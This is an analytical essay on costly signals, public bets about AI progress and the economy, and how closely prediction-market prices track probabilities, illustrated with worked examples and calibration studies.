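A costly signal is an act that informs others because it would cost too much for someone who lacked the belief or quality it signals. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with an example about education. Some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and employers can't tell them apart. A year of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 unit and the more productive ones 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else. That much schooling raises a worker's pay by 1 but costs the more productive workers 0.75 and the less productive ones 1.5, so only the more productive workers go. Employers can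 then tell the two groups apart, even if the school teaches nothing. If schooling cost everyone 0.5 a year, everyone would go and employers would learn nothing, however much the workers spent in total.

A bet can work the same way, because its expected cost depends on what the bettor believes. The researcher's bet on AGI was worth taking at a credence of 40% but not at 10%. Her acceptance is evidence that she holds the higher credence, as long as people with the lower one have no other reason to accept.

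### Paying people for accurate answers

Political scientists have tested how far unpaid statements differ from beliefs. In surveys, supporters of the US president's party often describe the economy more favourably than the president's opponents do. The review article *Partisan Bias in Surveys* notes that scholars have often treated such gaps as fairly direct evidence of different beliefs, even though many respondents make up their answers on the spot.

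Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered respondents small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they did not know. In two experiments, the payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions with a partisan slant. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, used nationally representative samples and tried to motivate accuracy with money and with on-screen appeals. Each significantly reduced partisan differences in what people reported about the economy.

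A small payment can get people to give the answer they think is more likely if they get only a little satisfaction from cheering for their side. Say a Democrat thinks it 70% likely that unemployment fell under a Republican president, but would get 30 cents' worth of satisfaction from saying it rose. Without payment, she says it rose. If a correct answer earns $1, she expects 70 cents from saying it fell and 60 cents from saying it rose (30 cents in money and 30 in satisfaction), so she switches. If it earns only 50 cents, the totals are 35 and 45 cents, so she still says it rose.

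These experiments support Tabarrok's view that even small bets change what people say, and they are a good reason to discount unpaid predictions about AI. But some of the improvement may not come from the money, since Prior and colleagues also got it with appeals. A payment also rewards people for matching the researchers' answer key, so a respondent who distrusts the official unemployment figure may report it anyway. And survey respondents have no audience, whereas a commentator might gain thousands of dollars' worth of attention from a striking prediction, so a $1 payment would not make him more careful.

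### Adding publicity to the formula

Let B be what the publicity is worth to the bettor in dollars, and assume she gets it whether she wins or loses. Her expected gain is now pW − (1 − p)S + B, so she accepts when

p ≥ (S − B) / (S + W).

For the bet on AGI, publicity worth $500 lowers the break-even probability from 25% to 12.5%. Publicity worth $1,000 or more lowers it to zero, so anyone would accept the bet regardless of what they believed.

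This break-even probability depends on the size of the stakes, unlike the ordinary one. If the researcher had risked $100,000 to win $300,000, the same $500 of publicity would have lowered her break-even probability only to 24.9%. Large stakes are therefore better evidence than small ones at the same odds, even if the onlooker knows nothing about the bettor's wealth.

Publicity can also make a bet more demanding, because the loser is embarrassed in front of an audience. A reader once complained to Caplan that a couple of hundred dollars is nothing to an academic, so small bets could not show much conviction. Caplan replied on Econlib (2010) that he and his opponents were betting "$100 plus reputation plus bragging rights". Let L be the value of the reputation that a losing bettor gives up and G the value of what a winner gains. The condition becomes

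p ≥ (S + L − B) / (S + L + W + G).

An academic who bets $100 at even odds would ordinarily need to be 50% confident of winning. If he would also lose $900 worth of reputation by losing and gain $100 worth by winning, he needs to be 1,000 / 1,200, or 83%, confident (with B at zero). The money itself can matter very little. A commenter who worked on a trading floor said that his colleagues often bet quarters, and that one of them taped the quarters he had won above his desk.

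Another commenter objected that an academic already risks his reputation by making the prediction, so adding $100 hardly changes anything. This is right if the prediction is precise and people will remember it. But most predictions are vague and soon forgotten, and betting on one does put his reputation at risk, mainly because the bet fixes the terms and the date. Either way, an onlooker can read S and W in the contract but has to guess B, L and G.

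### Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus is a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024. That December they announced a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

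Brundage's break-even probability is 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%. If the publicity is worth $5,000 to him, the break-even probability falls to 15,000 / 22,000, or 68%. Either figure implies a strong belief in rapid progress, but someone who is 68% confident expects to be wrong about one time in three, compared with one time in eleven for someone who is 91% confident.

Marcus needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even, so his acceptance shows only that he thinks his chance is at least about that high. If the publicity is worth $2,000 to him, he could have accepted even if he were almost certain of losing. The two men later added a note advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

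Brundage's side of the bet is harder to interpret because, according to a footnote, both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins. The result decides only who picks the charity. If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity would do half as much good per dollar as his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $10,000 rather than $20,000. His potential winnings shrink in the same proportion, so his break-even probability, ignoring publicity, remains 91%. But publicity worth $5,000 would now offset half of his possible loss instead of a quarter. The table assumes that both men would have given the same sums to charity without the bet.

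| Value to Brundage of $1 given to Marcus's charity | Effective stake | Break-even, no publicity | Break-even, publicity worth $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $20,000 | 91% | 68% |
| 50 cents | $10,000 | 91% | 45% |
| 75 cents | $5,000 | 91% | 0% |

On 6 January 2025, a week after the announcement, 54 forecasters had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Together they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If Brundage had agreed with them, he would have expected to lose $16,260, so the bet would have made sense only if the publicity was worth at least that much to him. It seems more likely that he disagreed with the forecasters. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection and review of such forecasts, reports that in 2025 he also predicted "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027".

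The list of tasks helps explain why the forecasters favoured Marcus. Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage can afford to miss only two tasks, so he loses unless AI manages at least one of these. The other seven are:

- follow a new film well enough to summarise it and answer questions about it
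- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

At the end of 2025, Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do the reading task, but could not do four of the ten. That appears to be the latest public grading of the whole list, and it is too old to describe AI in October 2026, particularly in programming and mathematics. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a forecast that AI had an 80% chance of playing Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026. Marcus and Brundage set a harder task, since their AI must quickly learn almost any new game. The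 final count will also depend on a panel of judges with broad discretion. They can accept a task nobody has attempted if they think it was feasible with modest spending, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

### How far the audience should update

Suppose a reader put the chance that AI would do eight of the tasks at 20% before she heard about the bet. Few people are 91% sure of anything so ambitious, so assume, using invented figures, that 3% of AI policy researchers would accept Brundage's side on its merits if AI is going to succeed, and 2% would if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and learning that a particular researcher has accepted raises her estimate from 20% to 27%.

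Suppose the bet also brings publicity, and one in eight of the other researchers would accept it for that reason, whatever they believe. The chance of acceptance becomes 15.1% if AI is going to succeed and 14.3% if it is not. The ratio of these chances falls to 1.06, and the reader's estimate that AI will succeed ends at 21%. Most researchers would still refuse, but those who accept for the publicity far outnumber those who accept because they are sure.

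How the reader hears about a bet also matters. If Marcus had been willing to bet with any of 100 researchers, none of them attracted by publicity and each deciding independently, the probability that at least one would accept is 95% if AI is going to succeed and 87% if it is not. Learning that someone accepted should then multiply the reader's odds that AI will succeed by only 1.1, even though learning that a particular researcher accepted would multiply them by 1.5. An open challenge on a popular blog will probably find a taker whether or not AI is going to succeed.

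### When someone declines

In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would remain roughly normal until 14 February 2029. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and expects AI to transform the economy. The market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, lists deBoer's 17 conditions, and he would lose if any one of them failed.

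| Area | What must hold on 14 February 2029 |
|---|---|
| Labour market | Unemployment at most 18%; participation at ages 25–54 at least 68%; no occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics down by half or more |
| Growth | Real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
| Prices and shares | S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; average inflation between −2% and 18% a year |
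| Companies | Median Fortune 500 profit margin between 2% and 35%; five largest firms at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services down by at most 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by at most 45%; median real wage in computing down by at most 60%; college wage premium at least 30% |
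| Inequality | Gini coefficient below 0.60; top 1% of earners below 35% of income; top 0.1% below 30% of wealth; median household income down by at most 40% relative to the mean |

Alexander turned down the three-year version. In his reply, quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he put his median date for AGI in the early 2030s, said such large economic effects might take a few years more, and offered to make the same bet for 2036. DeBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one, according to *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with him.

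That criticism would be fair if Alexander had predicted mass unemployment by 2029, but his refusal is consistent with his forecasts. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026), published that June, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2034, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A straight line between the two figures gives about 30% by early 2029. If the bet was at even odds, it would have favored him only if he thought the chance of at least one condition failing was above 50%. Even if AGI were certain to break a condition immediately, he would also have needed to see about a 29% chance of a condition failing if AGI did not arrive (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 = 0.5).

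The length of the list gave him some chance of that. If each condition had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, all 17 would hold only 60% of the time. Manifold's users also gave deBoer a 60% chance of winning on 18 February 2026, but apparently for a different reason. One user thought that no condition had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, except perhaps the one about occupational categories. If so, the other 16 would add at most 1.6 percentage points to deBoer's risk, and almost all of a 40% chance of losing would have to come from the occupational condition. Users disagreed about whether "category" meant a broad group of occupations or a narrow one, such as interpreters and translators. On the narrow reading, somebody could bet against deBoer because of machine translation while expecting the rest of the economy to continue as before.

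Kling could also sensibly bet on deBoer's side at even odds without sharing his opinion of AI. In *AI and the Economy*, he gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, setting aside the occupational clause, but rejected his scepticism because he thinks many or all of the benchmarks will be crossed within six or eight years. DeBoer commented under the post that he had struggled to find thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would not cross. US unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

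People also decline bets for reasons unrelated to the terms. Caplan thinks that many spouses, perhaps most, disapprove of betting, and that even small sums deter more than 95% of the people who disagree with him. When refusal is this common, it is very weak evidence of insincerity. If 5% of sincere people accept and no insincere people do, accepting proves sincerity, but a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which lowers an onlooker's confidence that the person is sincere from 50% to 49%. Refusals are more informative when someone has claimed near-certainty and the odds are generous. If half of sincere people would accept such an offer, and still no insincere people would, a refusal lowers that confidence from 50% to 33%.

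The economist Julian Simon won a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich on metal prices, but in 1995 he refused a second bet from Ehrlich and a colleague. *Care to Wager Again?* examines this episode. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) describes the offer as a list of 15 trends that would worsen between 1994 and 2004, including more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, higher temperatures and fewer species. Simon considered the trends too disconnected from human welfare. He could have expected them all to worsen and still believed that people's lives would improve, so his refusal does not show that he had lost faith in his theory.

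### What a settled bet proves

The first bet began in October 1980. Ehrlich expected population growth to make resources scarcer, while Simon expected people to find substitutes and new supplies. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of five metals: chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon had originally proposed a $10,000 bet but reduced it, saying that only the principle mattered. He would pay them the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of the metals rose over ten years, and they would pay him if it fell. The price fell by 36%, according to Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?* puts the group's loss at $576.07, which is more than 36% of $1,000 because consumer prices had risen by nearly 60%.

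Textbooks and newspaper columns have cited the result ever since, some as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) checked what would have happened if the same bet had started in other years. They used metal prices from 1900 to 2008, a span with 99 ten-year periods. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them and made an average return of 12.8%. He would have won 59.5% of the 25-year periods. The decade of the actual bet, 1980 to 1990, was one of the 15 worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 was the best.

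This is good evidence that Simon was lucky with his dates, but it does little to show that Ehrlich was right. The periods overlap heavily, since one starting in 1980 shares nine of its ten years with one starting in 1981. A century contains only ten separate decades, and Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Simon would have won five of the ten. Even if each decade were a coin toss, Ehrlich would win six or more out of ten about 38% of the time. If Simon's theory gave him, say, a 60% chance of winning in a typical decade and Ehrlich's theory gave Simon a 40% chance, Simon's one actual win would favour his theory by only 1.5 to 1.

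The form of the bet also makes it hard to infer either man's credence. *Better lucky than good* treats it as a short sale, in which Simon in effect sold Ehrlich's metals and had to buy them back ten years later. His winnings could not exceed the value of the metals, but his possible losses had no limit. If he had thought that the price had a 60% chance of falling by a fifth and a 40% chance of doubling, he would have thought he would probably win the bet but lose money on average, because the average price change is a rise of 28%. A person who accepts such a contract for the money expects the price to fall on average, which is different from thinking that it will probably fall.

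Lawn (2010) argues in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another, and so can't show whether resources as a whole are running out. If he is right, repeating the bet every decade of the century would not have settled Ehrlich and Simon's disagreement, even if the same man had won each time.

A loser can dismiss a result with the same kinds of argument. The environmental writer Donella Meadows describes a $100 bet on record temperatures between the climate scientist James Hansen and Hugh Ellsaesser. Hansen won within six months, when 1990 turned out to be the hottest year on all three agreed measures. Ellsaesser said Hansen had "lucked out" and that the result did not change his opinion. One warm year probably shouldn't have changed it much, but since he had accepted the bet, he should have been able to say in advance how much a loss would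 change it.

How strongly a bet's result favours one side depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two sides gave to that result. In the AI crash bet, Abramovitch put the chance of a crash at 4% and Remmelt put it at 25%, so "no crash" favours Abramovitch by only 1.28 to 1. Abramovitch would have to win 13 independent bets like it before the evidence in his favour passed 20 to 1. A crash would have favoured Remmelt by 6.25 to 1. People who bet against unlikely events can build up long winning records that show little about their judgement, and one loss can outweigh several wins.

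The same calculation can be applied to the bet between Marcus and Brundage, which runs to the end of 2027. If Marcus wins, the result will favour the Metaculus forecast, which gave him an 83% chance, over a forecast of 9% by about 9 to 1. But if Brundage accepted the bet partly for publicity, he may have given Marcus as much as a 32% chance, which would reduce the ratio to 2.6 to 1. Without knowing how sure Brundage was when he made the bet, onlookers can't tell how wrong he was if he loses.

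### A bet that two forecasters conceded early

In April 2022 an online post claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one would happen. Four were test results: more than 80% on every subject in MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for AI), more than 90% on a set of mathematics problems, more than 80% on competition-level programming problems, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run above a certain size or cost, a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles.

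They offered even odds on the period to the start of 2026, or 3 to 1 in their own favour on the period to the start of 2030. Taking the second offer meant risking $3,000 to win $1,000, which made sense only for someone at least 75% confident that two or more milestones would happen. Several readers objected that a person who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no reason to accept. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so such a person should consider them much more likely. Both points are reasonable, so it is hard to challenge a 30% forecast with a bet on something else.

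Two people accepted. One of them, who took half of the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500, wrote that "my goal is to convince people that I take my beliefs seriously". If that publicity was worth $500 to him, he needed a 50% chance of winning to break even, rather than 75%.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the first deadline. Their concessions are quite good evidence of what they had come to believe. On an even $500 bet, someone who still sees a 10% chance of winning gives up $100 in expectation by paying early, while someone who sees a 40% chance gives up $400. A reputation for candour might be worth $100 to some people, but fewer would give up $400 for it.

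In a retrospective, Barnett called the bet bad even for someone who expected AGI to take a long time. A model could get 25% on MMLU by guessing, and the trend already pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. Training compute had been doubling every six months, fast enough to pass their threshold in time. He thought most of the mathematics problems required little insight, and he learned that the programming tests sometimes accepted incorrect code. He still believed they had been right about the dishwashing robot.

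His diagnosis changes what an onlooker should conclude from the result. Suppose a reader gave the post's claim a 30% chance, and thought that if it was true, at least two milestones had a 95% chance of happening by 2026. If she gave them only a 20% chance if the claim was false, the result should raise her confidence in the claim to 67%. If she had noticed how easy the milestones were and gave them a 60% chance even if the claim was false, her confidence should rise only to 40%.

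One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the short timeline he had bet against. Barnett disagreed because he distinguished AI that scores very highly on college exams from AI that radically transforms the human condition. Over about two years, his median date for the first had moved from around 2030 to 2025, and for the second from around 2070 to 2047.

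## How far a prediction market price is a probability

The terms of Marcus and Brundage's bet reflect what two people were willing to accept. A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a named event happens. It lets thousands of people bet against one another at a price that can change with every trade. News reports often treat a price of 62 cents on a $1 contract as a 62% chance, which is right only if the price matches what traders believe on average and their beliefs match how often such events happen.

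The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms.

### From credences to a price

Suppose a trader offers to buy "yes" on an event at 40 cents, and the exchange matches her with someone who will pay 60 cents for "no". Whoever is right gets the combined $1. At that price, a trader who thinks the event is more than 40% likely expects to profit from buying "yes", and one who thinks it is less likely than that expects to profit from buying "no". If traders want more "yes" contracts than "no" contracts, the price of "yes" rises until the numbers match.

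The price depends on how much each trader buys as well as what each trader believes. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2006) assumed that traders have limited budgets and care only about expected dollars. Such a trader puts her whole budget on whichever side looks better, even if her credence is only a percentage point away from the price. At a price of 33 cents, $100 buys about 300 "yes" contracts or 150 "no" contracts. The two sides must hold equal numbers of contracts, so there must be twice as much money on "no" as on "yes". A third of the money must then belong to people with a credence above 33%. In general, if budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price m equals the share of traders whose credence is above m.

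This only loosely constrains the average credence, which Manski showed can be anywhere between m² and 2m − m². The average is lowest if a share m of the traders have a credence barely above m and everyone else has a credence of zero, which gives m × m. It is highest if a share m are certain of the event and everyone else is barely below m, which gives m + (1 − m)m. At a price of 50 cents, the average credence could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. At 5 cents, the range is 0.25% to 9.75%.

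Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, changed the assumption about risk. Their traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, like the bettors who follow the Kelly criterion. A trader with wealth y and credence q buys

y(q − m) / (m(1 − m))

contracts, where a negative number means that she buys "no". The market balances when these quantities add up to zero over all traders, which happens when

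m = Σ yq / Σ y.

The price is then the average credence, weighted by wealth. The table applies both models to three crowds of equally rich traders.

| Traders' credences | Average credence | Price if they maximise expected dollars | Price if they maximise expected log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 51%, half 0% | 25.5% | 50 cents | 25.5 cents |
| Half 60%, half 40% | 50% | 50 cents | 50 cents |
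| Half 100%, half 49% | 74.5% | 50 cents | 74.5 cents |

Manski's model and Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model differ here only in how traders respond to a small advantage. If the price is 50 cents and everyone in the first crowd has $100, Manski's model has the traders who put the probability at 51% and those who put it at 0% each stake the full $100, so the market balances. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the traders at 51% stake only $2 each because they have almost no advantage, while those at 0% still stake $100, so the price falls.

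Few people would stake all their money on a one-point advantage, so the second model is probably closer to how people trade. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other degrees of risk aversion. When traders' credences were spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within about a point of the average credence, and only traders with no risk aversion produced larger gaps. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* similarly concludes that Manski's result seems puzzling, given how well these markets forecast, only if one ignores risk aversion.

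Weighting by wealth can make a price more accurate, because people who have been right in the past have more money. In the logarithmic model, if the event happens, a trader's wealth is multiplied by q/m, their credence divided by the price. Two traders with $1,000 each and credences of 80% and 40% produce a price of 60 cents. If the event happens, they end up with $1,333 and $667, so the first has twice as much influence on the next price. But traders may have made their money on a different subject, so someone who grew rich on football contracts would also have a lot of influence on the price of a contract about AGI.

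Both models also assume that traders have no reason to hedge. Suppose everyone put the chance of AGI at 10% but, like the investor with the translation agencies, valued a dollar twice as much if AGI arrived. The price would then settle at 18 cents.

### How prices compare with outcomes

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with results for 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le estimated a slope b that converts the odds implied by the price into the odds at which events actually happened:

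actual odds = (odds implied by the price)^b

Calibration can be measured by the slope of events' actual log odds against the log odds implied by their prices. A slope of 1 means that prices match frequencies, and a higher slope means that prices are too close to 50 cents. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before they closed, the slope was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power of 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, so an event priced at 70 cents had roughly an 83% chance.

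The table gives Le's slopes for Kalshi. The last two columns use the slope for trades made more than a month before closing. They omit Le's second correction, which adjusts for any general tilt towards "yes" or "no".

| Subject | Slope, 12–24 hours before closing | Slope, over a month before | Chance implied by 70 cents | Chance implied by 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.73 | 81% | 2% |
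| Sports | 1.05 | 1.74 | 81% | 2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.36 | 76% | 5% |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.20 | 73% | 7% |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.37 | 76% | 5% |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 0.96 | 69% | 11% |

Most prices were good guides a day before the market closed, but worse more than a month before. Political prices were too close to 50 cents at nearly every length of time before closing, and Le found the same on Polymarket. One event can account for thousands of the 353 million trades, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trades would. Le's test of political trade sizes on Kalshi, for instance, covers only 850 separate events. When Le allowed for this, about half of the variation in the slopes was noise.

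Political prices were the worst calibrated of the six groups but had the best Brier score, at 0.119. Their calibration error was 0.024, compared with almost zero for the other subjects. Their resolution, the part of the score that measures how well prices separate likely events from unlikely ones, was 0.147, compared with 0.057 to 0.087 for the others. Political traders separated these events well but did not move prices far enough toward 0 or 1. A reader who knows this pattern can correct for it, as with Brier's rain forecasts.

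On Kalshi's political contracts, Le found that large trades took place at prices further from the truth than small trades did. The slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. The difference was smaller on Polymarket and could be due to chance. It would still be unwise to assume that a large stake comes from a well-informed trader.

Sports offer a cleaner test, because there are many games and each is settled within hours. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and ice hockey between March and May 2026. Prices matched results almost exactly between half an hour and four hours before the end of a game, but not in the last ten minutes. In ice hockey, teams priced between 10 and 40 cents at that stage almost never won.

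Moshrefi suggests that people who had backed the losing side were paying extra to get out. The pattern could also come from how the study sorted the trades. Nobody knows in advance that a hockey game will end within ten minutes, because an equaliser can send it into overtime. If a losing team draws level and goes on to win, trades from just before the equaliser fall outside the last ten minutes. The remaining trades come mostly from games where the leading team held on, so the losing team's price would look too high even if traders had judged its chances perfectly.

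Moshrefi also studied 12,639 multi-leg bets, which pay only if several teams all win. If the games are independent, the fair price is the product of the individual prices, so a bet on ten teams priced at 80 cents each should cost 10.7 cents. Bets on two to four games typically sold for about the right price, but bets on ten games sold for 22% too much, which would raise the price in this example to about 13 cents. Bets priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time. The 24% figure covers just 15 days, and many of the bets may have included the same popular teams, so a few upsets could account for part of the gap.

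### Favourite–longshot bias

Le's political prices are an example of favourite–longshot bias, which researchers have studied at racetracks since the 1940s. Bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes (longshots) and too little for likely ones (favourites). This may be because some enjoy the chance of a large win and others overestimate small probabilities.

The bias can also arise when traders' credences are right on average. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and traders' credences are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, so they average 80%. In Manski's model, the price equals the share of traders whose credence is above it, which here gives 71 cents. For an event with a 20% chance and credences spread evenly between zero and 40%, the price is 29 cents. Traders who maximise log wealth would produce the correct prices in both cases.

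*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) measured the bias using 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid off 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid off 87.4% of the time. For political contracts, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. Page and Clemen had no firm explanation for the larger bias in political contracts, but suggested that more people might be trying to manipulate their prices. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before a contract expired.

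### Why distant events are badly priced

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within the next four years, and the contract costs 5 cents. Someone who knows the true chance can bet against it by paying 95 cents for a "no" contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. She expects to make 4 cents. The same money in a savings account that pays 4% a year would earn her 16 cents with no risk. So she doesn't bet, and the price stays at five times the true probability.

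More generally, let p be the true probability, r the yearly return available elsewhere and T the number of years until the contract pays. Selling at a price m is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) / (1 − m) > (1 + r)^T.

With p at 1% and r at 4%, betting against the event is worthwhile only if the price is above 2.9 cents for a contract with six months to run, 4.8 cents for one with a year and 15.4 cents for one with four years. Buyers lose much less by waiting, since a 5-cent contract ties up only 5 cents. Pushing the price up therefore takes much less capital than pushing it down. For an almost certain event, the positions are reversed and the price stays too low.

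Page and Clemen added this cost of waiting to Manski's model, and it moved prices further towards 50 cents. Later writers often put the bias Page and Clemen measured at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives that range for contracts more than 100 days from expiry. The range looks like a mistake, because 4.7 is a gap between price and payoff rate, while 10.9 is a payoff rate. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid off 15.3% of the time, a gap of 4.7 points. The political ones paid off 10.9% of the time, a gap of 9.1 points. Both figures also include trades made within 100 days of expiry. The longest market in the data ran for 649 days, so a contract on AGI in 2030 is well outside what the study measured.

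The Forum post uses this bias to argue that traders underestimate slow democratic decline. One commenter correctly objected that the bias makes unlikely events look too likely. If it distorts the price of an unlikely and distant event, the true chance is lower than the price.

The interest traders lose by tying up their money cannot explain every high price for an unlikely event. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported that the price was 5 cents by 1 June. An infectious-disease researcher, however, called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low". With seven months to go, a seller who was sure there would be no declaration would have earned 5.3%, compared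 with about 2.3% in a savings account. Lost interest could therefore explain a price of a little over 2 cents, but not 5.

Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026). Polymarket pays 4% a year, but only in certain markets, and it can change the rate at any time. In these markets, a seller who would otherwise keep her money in a savings account at 4% loses no interest by waiting, so she would sell a contract on a 1% event at any price above about 1 cent. But a seller who expects 8% a year from shares would still need about 16 cents on the four-year contract.

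Maresca tested the effect of interest with language models that acted as traders. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years moved prices by only 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed 83% of the loss in accuracy. The simulated traders put 62% of their wealth into the market with interest, compared with 17% without it. These results suggest that interest helps, but they depend on how the models responded to instructions about risk, and real traders may have better uses for their money. As of February 2026, no contract lasting more than a year and a half had both opened and settled since the exchanges began paying interest, so there was no direct evidence from real markets.

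### Contracts on AI

AI is a small part of what people trade. A review in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found dozens of markets about AI on the two exchanges. Trading volume was about $25 million on which company would have the best model on a given date, compared with $3.8 billion on wars, epidemics and similar risks. About 90% of Kalshi's volume was on sports. Volume overstates the money at risk because it counts a contract again each time someone resells it.

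A typical Kalshi question is which AI will be the best this week. The exchange settles it using Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The review describes these markets as too short and too poorly defined to help anyone make a decision. Its author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has a reason to criticize prediction markets, but the criticism seems fair. A model can win the most votes because people like its style, and a contract that expires on Saturday doesn't help a firm choose a supplier for next year.

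Release dates attract money too. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. Traders probably prefer such questions because they get their money back within days and because a release date or a leaderboard is easy to check, while people can argue about AGI indefinitely. Exchanges probably prefer them because they earn more in fees. Kalshi charges 0.07 × m × (1 − m) dollars per contract at a price of m dollars, or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. Someone who buys $1,000 of contracts at 50 cents therefore pays $35. If she does this every week, she pays $1,820 a year, but if she buys once and holds until 2030, she pays only $35 in total.

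According to the same article, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing within the following year that it had developed AGI. These contracts settle on the announcement, and a company could claim to have AGI when few others would agree, or build it and say nothing. The table shows three sets of beliefs that would each justify a price of about 12 cents.

| Chance of AGI within the year | Chance of an announcement if there is AGI | Chance of an announcement if there is not | Fair price |
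|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 11% | 12 cents |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 12.5 cents |
| 20% | 60% | 0% | 12 cents |

Even as a forecast of the announcement, the price needs correcting, and nobody knows by how much. Le's study does not report a slope for AI contracts. The chance of the announcement would be about 4% if a 13-cent price behaved like a political price more than a month before closing, and about 14% if it behaved like an entertainment price.

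Low volume makes distant contracts even less reliable. Asterisk's review found that higher-volume markets were more accurate among those lasting 90 days or more, but it found no significant relationship between volume and accuracy among shorter ones. Volume therefore matters most for long-running contracts such as those on AGI, but traders have little reason to put money into them.

### Trading on inside knowledge

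Hundreds of employees may also know a release date in advance. The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop their staff from betting on confidential information.

Such trades can make prices more accurate. Suppose a market maker, who offers both to buy and to sell, puts the chance that a model will come out this week at 30%. One trader in ten is an employee who knows the answer, and the other nine buy or sell at random. The chance that the next order is to buy is 55% if the release is coming and 45% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 1.22. After one purchase, the market maker should raise her estimate to 34%. Once purchases outnumber sales by ten, her estimate should be 76%. Other people can then see from the price that a release is likely, even though the company has said nothing.

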